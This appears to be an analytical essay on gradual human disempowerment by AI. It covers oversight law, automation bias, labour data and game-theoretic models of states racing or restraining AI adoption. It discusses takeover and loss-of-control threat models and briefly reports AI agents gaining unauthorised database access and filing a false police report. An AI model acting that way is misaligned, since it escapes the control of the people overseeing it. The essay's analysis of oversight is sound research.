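Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1,100 of the 1.5 million. The other two kinds each appeared in 0.01% to 0.1% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting sending a message that the AI had written. They found such signs for distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, for distorted actions in 0.018%, and for value judgements in none.

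About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use. In one group of conversations, users asked for romantic messages 50 to 100 times or more. Claude supplied the exact words and emojis and advised them when to press send, and they immediately returned for the next instruction. Some users who sent messages written by AI later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

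These rates could be too high or too low. People who regret following the advice may never return to report it, so Sharma and colleagues consider their count of actual harm a likely minimum. The ratings also came from an AI model. They fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test, because the scale has only four levels and a model that always answered "mild" would pass on every case that wasn't severe.

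Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, though the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed over that time. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trains on approval could therefore make such conversations more common without intending to, which is the problem OpenAI ran into with its flattering update.

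The study provides less evidence about a gradual takeover than its title suggests. Its definition doesn't count people as disempowered merely because they lose a skill, defer to an expert, or see the world clearly but can't change it. Kulveit and colleagues worry about people in that last position. The sample also didn't include companies that run AI in their own systems, where an unreviewed decision affects strangers. Sharma and colleagues do suggest a link to gradual takeover, though their data don't test it. In their account, teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone even if the AI has distorted what the team's members want, so that important work slowly stops reflecting human values.

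### Jobs lost and jobs never offered

Employment is one measure of how far AI has taken people's place in the economy, and the estimated job losses so far are small. Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. That count excludes frozen vacancies and teams that shrink as people leave. Using its own model, the bank estimated as of June a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects, which over a year is less than 0.1% of American employment.

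Announced job cuts that employers attributed to AI also fell, from a record 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October, according to the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked firms how AI had changed their total employment over six months; 2.0% reported a decrease, 2.3% an increase and the rest no change. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on jobs over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to increase employment by 0.5%.

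Young people may be the exception. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found an employment gap of about 19% for 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, a result Faisal (2026) cites in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*. Lichtenberg reports that unemployment among young tech workers has also risen and is now higher than among tech workers overall.

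Both results would make sense if employers were keeping their current staff but hiring fewer beginners, which would not show up in layoff counts. But a weak economy could have the same effect, and employers have blamed more of their 2026 job cuts on market and economic conditions than on AI. None of this resembles the collapse in demand for human work that gradual disempowerment requires.

Having fewer beginners would still matter for delegation, because beginners become the people who can check the work. Kulveit and colleagues describe a related pattern, anticipatory disinvestment, in which firms and workers invest less in learning a task once people expect AI to take it over, which makes the takeover more likely. This could happen even if the expectation was wrong at first.

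In the Census working paper, firms that used AI in more business functions, or invested more in it, were more likely to report job cuts. Use by individual workers had no significant link to cuts once the researchers accounted for those two factors. This is only a correlation, but it is another reason not to judge AI's effects by the number of people who use a chatbot.

### Whether slow organisations protect people

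All these figures suggest that organisations change much more slowly than AI does. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect this to continue. They think AI's abilities will keep improving quickly and that it will transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor made the argument more fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), claiming that in areas where safety matters, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention.

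The evidence so far supports those who expect AI adoption to be slow. Armstrong and Shah describe companies that blocked ChatGPT at first, set up task forces, and three years later were still trying to get beyond demonstrations. But slow adoption protects human influence only if it changes the eventual outcome or if people use the extra time.

A simple model separates these possibilities. Suppose AI could competently make 80% of an insurer's decisions, and the insurer has handed over 10%. Each year it closes a fixed fraction *f* of the gap between the two. After *t* years, the share it has handed over is

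80% − 70% × (1 − *f*)^*t*

| Part of the gap closed each year (*f*) | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39% | 56% | 71% |
| 30% | 68% | 78% | 80% |

The slow insurer takes about eight years to hand over half its decisions, and the fast one takes about two and a half. Both are heading for 80%. Friction of this kind gives people more than five extra years, which is valuable if they use the time to choose which decisions to keep. Otherwise it only delays the same outcome. A lasting reason to keep people involved, such as customers who insist on a human decision, instead lowers the 80% itself.

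Some friction may last. In Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026), sceptics of Goldman's forecasts argue that bosses keep people employed for reasons that have little to do with output. That would protect workers' incomes better than their influence. An insurance adjuster who keeps her job and salary after an AI system takes over her claims no longer decides anything, and if she went on strike, the system would still process them.

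Other friction may only delay change. Joseph Briggs of Goldman found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. If that pattern holds, years with few such layoffs could be followed by many at once in a recession, when workers have the least bargaining power and governments have other emergencies. American payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026, against a forecast gain of 90,000. One bad month is not a recession, but this prediction could be tested fairly soon.

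The argument that friction will slow the handover of decisions is weakest where AI is already in place. Bringing AI into a claims department takes years because the company has to buy software, connect old databases and retrain staff. Once that is done, a manager can drop the requirement for human sign-off with an email. A country could therefore adopt AI slowly over a decade and then hand over decisions quickly, and nobody could predict the handover from the adoption figures.

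Kapoor and colleagues also report a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Its weaker performance on open-ended tasks should slow the handover of matters like corporate strategy. But bad answers are also harder to recognize on these tasks, so poor performance discourages delegation least in the decisions that matter most for steering a company or a state.

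They write that slowing change can buy time to shape the technology, but that protecting the status quo as a goal in itself also blocks real benefits, and they cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They want to reform institutions and make society more resilient. That is reasonable, but some reforms that remove delays would also remove points at which a person can say no. Speeding up a drug trial with better computer models takes away little human influence if officials still decide whether to approve the drug, but much more if an AI system decides.

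### What a measure of human influence would count

Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track how far human influence has eroded. EconoTimes lists four of their proposed indicators, but current data doesn't come close to measuring any of them.

| Proposed indicator | Nearest figure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of economic output | A quarter of US businesses use AI | How much of their output it produces |
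| AI's role in major corporate decisions | 45% of firms with AI use it in strategy and business development | Whether it advises or decides |
| Cultural content that AI produces | Writing is a leading use of generative AI at work | How much of what people read or watch comes from AI |
| AI's use in policy and law | Some British MPs appear to use it to help write speeches, as Sharma and colleagues note | Whether it changes what parliaments and courts decide |

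Kulveit and colleagues don't say how high any of these measures must rise before a government should act. A high value wouldn't always be bad, since AI could produce half of a country's output while people still set its goals. A low value could also be misleading, because AI could write very little law but still choose which complaints a minister sees.

More direct measures seem feasible. The Census Bureau already surveys 200,000 businesses at a time, and it could ask them whether AI made any decisions in the past two weeks that took effect without a person's approval, and if so, what kinds. To test whether reviewers check what they approve, auditors could insert deliberate mistakes and count how many the reviewers catch, much as airports project images of weapons onto luggage scans to test their screeners. This would distinguish a reviewer who approves 99% of an AI system's decisions because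 the system is excellent from one who has stopped reading them.

Companies could also test whether they can take decisions back from AI by running a department without its AI system for a day or a week. The backlog would show how dependent they had become, and repeating the test would show whether that dependence was growing.

Any of these measures could become a proxy of the kind Christiano describes. If regulators rewarded a high rate of human approval, companies would hire people to click "approve". Measuring how often reviewers catch planted mistakes is harder to game, as long as the AI system can't recognise the mistakes and point them out.

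## Whether laws, taxes and public resistance can slow adoption within a country

A government that wanted to slow the handover of decisions to AI could require people to make them, tax the use of AI, make companies pay for the harm it causes, or restrict what AI systems may own. Workers can also negotiate limits in their contracts. Requiring people to make decisions slows only the delegation of those decisions, such as whether to refuse a claim, while a tax also slows other uses of AI, such as drafting letters.

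### Required human decisions

The best-known rule requiring human oversight of AI is in the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. When a system identifies someone remotely, for example by their face, nobody may act on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police and border agencies are exempt from this requirement where it would be disproportionate under the law.

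The rule is less demanding than it seems because it allows AI to make each decision as long as someone can step in. For example, an employer could let AI rank every job applicant if a member of staff could overrule it.

It also doesn't apply yet. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed many of them. According to National Law Review, the new start date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit and policing. For systems built into products, it is 2 August 2028, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

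Developers will pay to build the controls, and the organisations that use the systems will pay for the overseers' time. The simplest way to avoid both costs is to argue that a system isn't high-risk. Lawmakers foresaw this, so companies that claim an exemption must still register their systems. A company can also have an overseer who approves everything, which is harder to prevent because it can happen unintentionally.

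### Why a reviewer can become a formality

Psychologists documented over-reliance on automation long before today's AI. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computerised aid. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with only the gauges. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

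A follow-up experiment, *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), found that pairs made these mistakes as often as people working alone. Teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no better at noticing what the aid had missed. Both findings raise doubts about the AI Act's reliance on awareness of the bias and, for remote identification, on a second person. But the Act requires the two people to check separately, which may work better than checking as a crew.

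Expertise helps people catch an AI system's mistakes, but even experts miss many of them. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists 50 breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82% to about 45%.

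Those radiologists had no reason to hurry, but an employer may prefer its reviewers not to check carefully. Suppose a careful check costs an insurer £5 in staff time and catches every mistake, and each uncaught mistake costs the insurer £200 to put right. If the AI system gets 5% of claims wrong, a check saves £10 on average, which is more than it costs. If a better system gets only 1% wrong, a check saves £2, and the insurer gains by telling its staff to skip it. A mistake might also cost the customer £2,000, but the insurer doesn't bear that loss.

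Regulators would struggle to detect whether human oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes how hard it is to define effective oversight, or to define when an overseer understands a system well enough. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists, but not that anyone would press it. A partial remedy would be to make reviewers record their own decision on a random sample of cases before they see the AI system's answer. Their agreement with the system on those cases would then be real evidence, because they could not have copied its answer. This would add little work.

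### Taxes on AI use

Language models read and write text in short pieces called tokens, and AI companies usually bill by the token. In *Position*, a conference paper on token taxes, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue that researchers should work out how to add a surcharge to those bills. At a rate of 10%, an AI company would pay 10 cents in tax for every dollar it billed. The tax would go to the country where people use the model, so countries without their own AI companies would also receive revenue.

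AI companies might pass the cost of the tax on to their customers, and Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that people who can barely afford AI might have to give it up. Businesses wouldn't pay the tax on AI they buy, because it would cover only final consumption, such as a student getting help with an essay. This exemption protects investment, but it means the tax would do little to slow the changes that matter most here, such as an insurer replacing its adjusters with AI. The exemption also fits badly with one of the paper's reasons for taxing AI, which is that governments encourage automation by taxing labour more heavily than capital.

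Taxing businesses too would make little difference at such a low rate. If AI does for £1 what costs £20 in wages, a 10% tax raises its price to £1.10. The rate would have to reach 1,900% for the AI to cost as much as the worker. Tokens are also a poor measure of influence, since a model can reject a mortgage application in one sentence and use thousands of tokens on a bedtime story.

AI companies could evade the tax by under-reporting tokens, because there are several valid ways to divide the same text, or by secretly running a cheaper model than the one they billed for. Irwin and colleagues concede that both problems are unsolved. They want the cloud companies that run the models to check the token counts. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount for each type of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect how the model produced its output. Businesses could also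 run open-source models on their own computers, where no cloud company would see them. Finding those might require an international register of advanced chips.

The tax might still be worthwhile for its revenue, which could support people who lose their jobs, but it would probably come too late to slow adoption. Irwin and colleagues want governments to legislate early, while they still depend on their citizens, but suggest that the tax could wait until AI produces transformative growth or profits.

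### Liability and limits on ownership

Liability would change the insurer's calculation. If customers could recover their £2,000, each mistake would cost the insurer £2,200. A check would then save £22 even with the better system, so the insurer would want careful reviewers. But if only one customer in ten claimed compensation, a check would save only £4 and the insurer would skip it again.

Companies can reduce their liability by settling quietly, by limiting it in their contracts, or by running risky systems through a subsidiary with few assets. The largest harms might also exceed what anyone could pay. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a stock-market filing in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A gradual loss of human influence,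 however, may not give anyone grounds to sue. For example, a customer can sue an insurer for refusing a claim, but can't sue because the people who know how to judge claims have disappeared.

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest restricting AI systems' ownership of assets and their participation in markets. A ban on ownership would change little today, because AI systems can't legally own anything. It would help prevent wealth from passing to AI systems, as Beren feared, but it would do much less to preserve control, because owners can keep their property and still lose control of it to AI managers. Someone could also get around the ban by lending their name to a company that an AI system ran for its own ends. Keeping AI out of markets would preserve more control, but companies would lose automated trading and purchasing that they value, so they would press for exemptions.

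### Contracts that limit automation

Hollywood's film and television writers won some of the best-known limits on AI in 2023, after a 148-day strike. The studios agreed that text written by AI would not count as literary material, which protects writers' pay and credits. They also agreed not to force writers to use AI, and to tell writers when material given to them was generated by AI. The contract did not ban AI, and writers could still use it if the studio consented.

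More recent agreements cover smaller groups. Unionised journalists at Reuters voted overwhelmingly in November 2026 to authorise a strike, after a year of negotiations. *Reuters Union Averts Strike With Tentative Contract Touting 12% Wage Lift* (Lindsay, 2026) reports that they called it off in December after reaching a tentative contract with a 12% pay rise and guardrails on AI. In October, seven workers at a Washington bookshop approved a three-year contract under which AI may enhance their work but not replace them. Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause* reports that the union's national bargaining staff supplied the clause, so other branches could easily copy it. The bookshop probably gave up little by agreeing to it, because AI can't yet do tasks such as shelving books.

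When the limits in such contracts prevent savings, employers bear most of the cost and may pass some of it on to customers. Depending on the wording, an employer may still be able to automate by not replacing workers who leave. A competitor without a union can also automate freely and take the employer's customers. Fewer than one in ten US private-sector workers belong to a union, so most employers face no such limits.

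Reuters had a reason to settle because it still needed its journalists. Workers who wait until AI can do their jobs will have much less bargaining power, so these contracts are most useful when the threat still seems remote.

### Whether such limits would last

Kulveit and colleagues expect most limits on AI's influence to be stopgaps. Every limit sacrifices some of the value AI could provide, and the more it sacrifices, the more people gain by getting around it. Companies may delegate decisions to AI regardless of the law. A country that keeps its limits while others don't may also fall behind economically.

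Penalties can counter part of this pressure if they grow with the gains from breaking the rules. For example, a company might save £1 million a year by ignoring a rule that humans must make certain decisions, with a 20% chance each year of a £10 million fine. The expected fine is £2 million a year, so the company obeys. If better AI raises the saving by 30% a year, the saving will exceed the expected fine within three years. But if the fine were six times that year's saving, the expected fine would always be 1.2 times the saving, so obeying would remain cheaper.

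Scaling the fines wouldn't stop companies from spending their gains on changing the law. Before the AI Act's oversight duties had applied, lawmakers amended the law to postpone them by at least 16 months, which fits Kulveit and colleagues' prediction. However, National Law Review warns companies against treating the amendment as a general pause in regulation. The amendment also bans using AI to generate sexual images of people without their consent. This suggests that lawmakers will still restrict AI where the harm is obvious and the ban costs most businesses little. Rules that protect human influence are unlikely to meet both conditions.

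*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) is more pessimistic. In its simulation, people irreversibly lose the capacity to govern after 15 to 20 years without safeguards, and after 25 to 35 years with them. The simulation assumes the feedback that causes this decline, so these figures are not a forecast. Still, the safeguards delay the simulated loss by a decade or more, and Kulveit and colleagues call such measures potentially important steps towards more robust solutions.

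### Conflict and backlash

The prediction that limits will erode assumes weak public pressure to keep them, but Jedlička complains that gradual scenarios leave out opposition. In his account, people react to what they believe about AI, whatever its measured effects. If a company blames AI for layoffs that bad management caused, its workers may still turn against AI. Unions, parties and campaigns can then turn that anger into demands.

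Resistance also creates opponents. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", including workers and suppliers whose incomes depend on the industry, facing "anti-AI radicals" who have lost jobs or autonomy. He coins the term "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of powerful AI are strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen before such AI exists, and might even prevent it from being built.

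Jedlička's historical examples support only part of his case. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, but he acknowledges that the direct effects were often short-lived. He thinks today's workers may do better because many of them are skilled professionals who can organise more easily. He also accepts that governments might suppress unrest, which could entrench the existing order for decades. This concession is serious because Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make suppression easier.

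Recent evidence supports Jedlička's claim that people won't stay passive. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. The writers and the Reuters journalists turned similar concerns into contract terms. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

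Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs accuse the companies of violating a California law against unfair competition by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems. They list incidents in which AI agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. They also quote the companies' leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. To show that they were harmed themselves, the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work.

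Even a complete victory would slow adoption only indirectly, because it would stop new models but companies could keep handing decisions to the ones they already have. The complaint is also aimed mainly at AI systems that visibly misbehave, as were the proposals in Congress after the July incidents.

Legislators have done less than campaigners want. By mid-November, Congress had not regulated AI, and President Trump had encouraged companies to regulate themselves, though he was open to more guardrails. Swenson reported that this might change because Democrats, who had just won back control of Congress, stress the need for regulation.

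So far, Jedlička seems right that people will resist, but Kulveit and colleagues seem right that resistance may not achieve much. AI use among American businesses rose by about seven percentage points in a year despite the resistance. This is an early and rather weak test, because AI has not yet caused mass layoffs. A recession that brought them could produce a much larger backlash, but even that might not protect human influence. Voters angry about lost jobs could win generous compensation while their government kept automating its own decisions.

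### What slowing down would cost

The simplest argument against slowing adoption is that people would miss out on its benefits. If AI could prevent 200 deaths a year in a country's hospitals, a five-year delay would result in 1,000 preventable deaths. Those patients could in principle be identified, but nobody can say how much the delay would have reduced the risk of a gradual takeover. Slowing adoption in hospitals as well as claims departments therefore needs a stronger justification than slowing it only for decisions that threaten human influence.

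Refusing to use AI can also reduce people's influence. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, argues that groups that won't engage with AI or acknowledge its abilities make themselves less relevant to how it develops. It also argues that legislators and institutions can still choose how to balance efficiency, safety and individual autonomy, rather than accept whatever the market produces.

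The problem is worse for governments because they have to supervise everyone else. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) warned that the US government was falling behind the companies it regulates. Private-sector job listings were four times as likely as government ones to involve AI, and the Department of Defense accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts. Civilian regulators without AI might be unable to follow what companies' AI systems were doing or respond in time.

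Slowing adoption now could also make it more reckless later. Vaintrob expects the pressure on agencies to automate to keep growing, so a crisis could push them to adopt AI quickly. They would have less time to test it, fewer experts of their own and less bargaining power over suppliers. They would probably also drop any burdensome safeguards when they needed them most. This is a good argument for simple rules that officials can follow in an emergency, but a weaker one against having rules.

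Federal agencies have since adopted AI faster, reporting about 700 uses in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025, according to TechRadar's *As the Federal Government races to adopt AI*. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* found that a handful of large agencies accounted for most of this use. Staff shortages, a cautious culture, procurement problems and low public trust held others back. Pressure from the top doesn't necessarily speed adoption. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* argues that the Department of Government Efficiency, which was supposed to modernise federal technology, may have made it harder for agencies to adopt AI. These figures don't show whether agencies now supervise AI companies any better.

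Government adoption also carries the danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because a state that automates its offices needs the cooperation of fewer people. Vaintrob recognises that relying on AI could weaken oversight of the companies that supply it, or let whoever controls the systems subvert democratic processes. Vaintrob therefore rejects a general choice between speeding up and slowing down, and would judge each measure by its own benefits and drawbacks. A financial regulator could use AI to search millions of trades for signs of fraud while officials still decided whom to prosecute. This would increase human influence over markets, but letting the AI make that decision would reduce it.

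### Limiting delegation but not use

A narrower limit on adoption could let people use AI freely for research, drafting and advice but reserve the most consequential decisions for humans. Whether this would preserve most of the benefit depends on how much of the saving comes from delegating those decisions to AI.

An insurer's staff might handle 9,000 small claims a year at 20 minutes each and 500 large ones at three hours each, for a total of 4,500 hours. If AI prepares the large claims but a person still spends an hour deciding each one, the insurer gives up only 500 hours of possible savings. Staff could also settle a tenth of the small claims without AI to keep their skills and train beginners.

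| Arrangement | Hours saved | Share of possible saving |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides every claim | 4,500 | 100% |
| People decide the large claims, with AI's help | 4,000 | 89% |
| People also settle a tenth of the small claims themselves | 3,700 | 82% |

The limit would have much greater drawbacks where speed matters, as in defending a network against a cyberattack, or where most decisions are too important to delegate. It would also be hard to define which decisions it covers, because a company could split one large decision into many small ones, and thousands of small refusals can together amount to a policy that nobody chose. A rule could deal with this by requiring people to set and regularly review the policy behind the small decisions. Sahoo would reserve some decisions for people even where AI would decide better, because people who never deliberate lose the ability.

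This approach is the most promising domestic measure against a gradual AI takeover because it sacrifices relatively little, which gives companies less reason to evade it. Human review could still become a formality, so it would need the kind of testing described above. The approach does much less against gradual disempowerment. In the second row of the table, people still decide every large claim, but the insurer needs only 500 hours of their work instead of 4,500. Most of its staff could lose their jobs and their power to strike.

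## Whether rival states can slow adoption together

A country whose laws reserve important decisions for people gives up some speed and output, and a rival without such laws can gain on it. Suppose two countries have equally large economies that both grow at 3% a year, until one country hands far more work and decisions to AI and its growth rises to 6%. After ten years its economy is a third larger than the other's, and after twenty it is 78% larger. It can spend the difference on weapons, research and loans to the other country's allies. The slower country must then copy it or accept a weaker position, even if its citizens had good reasons for holding back.

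### Selection among states

Competition between states has shaped how people are governed before. In late medieval Europe, territorial kingdoms competed with city-states and leagues of trading towns. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, argues that the kingdoms' institutions gave them an advantage. Kingdoms standardised such things as weights and measures, and this more rational economy went along with a greater capacity to wage war. Kings could prevail even if the towns' merchants didn't prefer them. If governments run largely by AI turned out to be stronger, competition could favour them in the same way, whatever their citizens wanted.

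This is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and shapes society more than society shapes it. Scholars mostly use the term to dismiss other people's claims, but a conditional version is easier to defend. When states compete hard for wealth and military power, a technology that adds to either will spread even if people dislike it, though people have more choice when competition is weak.

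*Technological Change and the International System* examines how states adopted technology over the past two hundred years and finds that they adopted it faster when power was less concentrated in a few states. The paper's explanation is that leaders promote new technology because they fear being vulnerable to attack or coercion. Japan's history fits this explanation. Its Tokugawa rulers restricted firearms and most foreign contact for more than two centuries, which was safe while no strong rival was near. Twenty years after American warships arrived in 1853, Japan had a conscript army.

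China's rise has made power less concentrated than it was in the 1990s, so this finding suggests that the pressure to adopt AI will be strong. But it also means the pressure can change. States rarely conquer one another today, and many poor, weak countries survive. Competition therefore works mainly through leaders' fears, and an agreement that eased those fears would weaken it.

The selection argument also assumes that delegation makes a state stronger. No technology of the past two centuries could take over the decisions of the government that adopted it. A state with misaligned AI systems might grow faster than its rivals for years before it lost control of them, and by then the rivals would have copied it.

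### When each side would hold back if the other did

In an assurance game, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, a government prefers to hold back as long as its rival does too, and adopts only because it can't be sure its rival will. The table gives one side's payoffs in such a game.

| | Rival holds back | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Adopt | 2.5 | 2 |

Adopting alone is worth less than joint restraint here because the adopter gains an advantage but risks losing control of its own systems. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when

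3*p* > 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.8.

If two governments are each only 70% sure that the other will slow adoption, both will adopt and get a payoff of 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by slowing together. Neither is trying to exploit the other, so a convincing promise to slow down might be enough to change the outcome. In a prisoner's dilemma, it wouldn't be.

Large groups of states have more trouble coordinating restraint. If restraint is worthwhile only when every state joins in, and each of ten other states independently has a 95% chance of joining, the chance that all ten join is only about 60%. A deal between the two leading powers is therefore a more realistic start than a treaty among all countries, provided the two could accept some adoption elsewhere.

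Whether governments face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends partly on how dangerous they think AI is. Suppose joint restraint is worth 3 to a state, while adopting alone is worth 4 if it goes well and nothing if the state loses control of its AI systems. Leaders who put the chance of losing control at 10% value adopting alone at 3.6, which is more than joint restraint, so they face a prisoner's dilemma. Leaders who put it at 30% value adopting alone at only 2.8, so they face an assurance game. The game changes from one to the other at 25%. Good evidence about the danger could therefore do more than a treaty, because it could change which outcome each side prefers.

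These payoffs belong to the leaders, not to their citizens. A president who expects to leave office in four years may care little about a loss of human influence that would take twenty years. Leaders would also be among the last people to lose influence.

### What verification can and can't do

Inspections reduce the need for trust. Suppose that a state that catches its rival adopting in secret can respond by adopting too. It starts late but gets 1.8 instead of 0, and the rival gets 2.2 for its short head start. The table shows how sure a state must be that its rival will hold back before restraint is the better choice. The last column is for a prisoner's dilemma in which undetected cheating is worth 4 instead of 2.5.

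| Chance of catching a cheat | Confidence needed if cheating pays 2.5 | Confidence needed if cheating pays 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | Restraint never pays |
| 50% | 63% | Restraint never pays |
| 90% | 33% | 38% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |

Once the chance of detection exceeds about 56%, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, because a state that cheats can no longer expect to gain. These numbers depend on the victim being able to catch up. In a sudden race, a head start of a few months might decide the outcome, even if the victim discovered it. Gradual adoption takes years, so late discovery is less damaging and agreements are easier to sustain.

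The 1972 treaty against biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing it. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged this twenty years later. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty. It could do this because it had nuclear weapons and didn't need to match its rival's biological arsenal. A government that believed its economy and army depended on AI would find such unilateral restraint much harder.

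Inspectors could check some limits on AI fairly easily. Training the most advanced models takes huge data centres full of specialised chips, and satellites can photograph the buildings and their power supply. Delegating decisions to AI leaves far fewer traces, and an inspector can't see whether officials weigh each decision or just approve it. A company's auditors could test this by planting mistakes, but no general staff would let a rival do that in its war planning.

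A cap on computing power is easier to verify than a limit on delegation, but it would slow medical research along with everything else. A limit on delegation would sacrifice much less, but each side would have to take most of the other's compliance on trust.

### A race in which knowledge adds to the danger

Openness about AI can also do harm. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest skill minus care. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

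A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster, and when *e* is 0, it doesn't mind who wins safely.

If nobody knows any team's skill, including their own, each of *n* teams chooses a level of care equal to

*μ*/(*ne*),

up to a maximum of 1. If everyone knows everyone's skill, the leading team chooses Δ/*e*, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the team in second place. Any more care would let the second team overtake it profitably. With *μ* set to 1, the chance of disaster is as follows.

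| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any skill levels | Everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

In every case, the danger is greater when teams know where they stand relative to each other. Two teams that know they are nearly level keep cutting safety precautions to get ahead until hardly any are left, while teams that don't know their positions cut them more moderately. Less enmity between teams reduces the danger a great deal, and adding more teams increases it.

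This result doesn't contradict the case for inspections, because the two concern different information. Restraint requires each side to know that the other is keeping to the agreement, while the danger in the race comes from knowing how close the other is to winning. Inspectors could in principle report only whether a state had exceeded a limit, but anyone who counts a rival's chips also learns something about its abilities.

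The model suits a sudden takeover better than a gradual one because its teams compete for a single prize and can't agree to stop. When states adopt AI over decades, there is no single point at which one of them wins, and they can watch one another and change course. The result about enmity seems more likely to apply to gradual adoption than the result about information, because a government that could tolerate its rival's success would have less reason to take risks in either setting.

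### Whether societies have ever said no

The claim that restraint must fail is partly about history. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but not stop from flowing into a valley. They have a commercial interest in this conclusion because they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, but the conclusion could still be correct.

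They argue first that inventions arrive when the groundwork is in place, regardless of who is working on them. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigation, currency, tax officials and a professional army in a society that had developed separately from his own for more than 10,000 years.

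This is good evidence that stopping one inventor won't stop an invention. It is much weaker evidence about whether restraint can work, because nobody was trying to prevent the telephone. Invention also doesn't guarantee use. Ancient Mexicans put wheels on small figurines but didn't build carts, probably because they had no animals to pull them. The example supports the view that incentives decide what people adopt, but it also shows that incentives differ from place to place. Governments can change some of those incentives.

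The failed bans that Barnett and colleagues cite are more relevant. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printers but couldn't contain Protestantism. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s, the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and its restrictions collapsed within five years as the software spread online.

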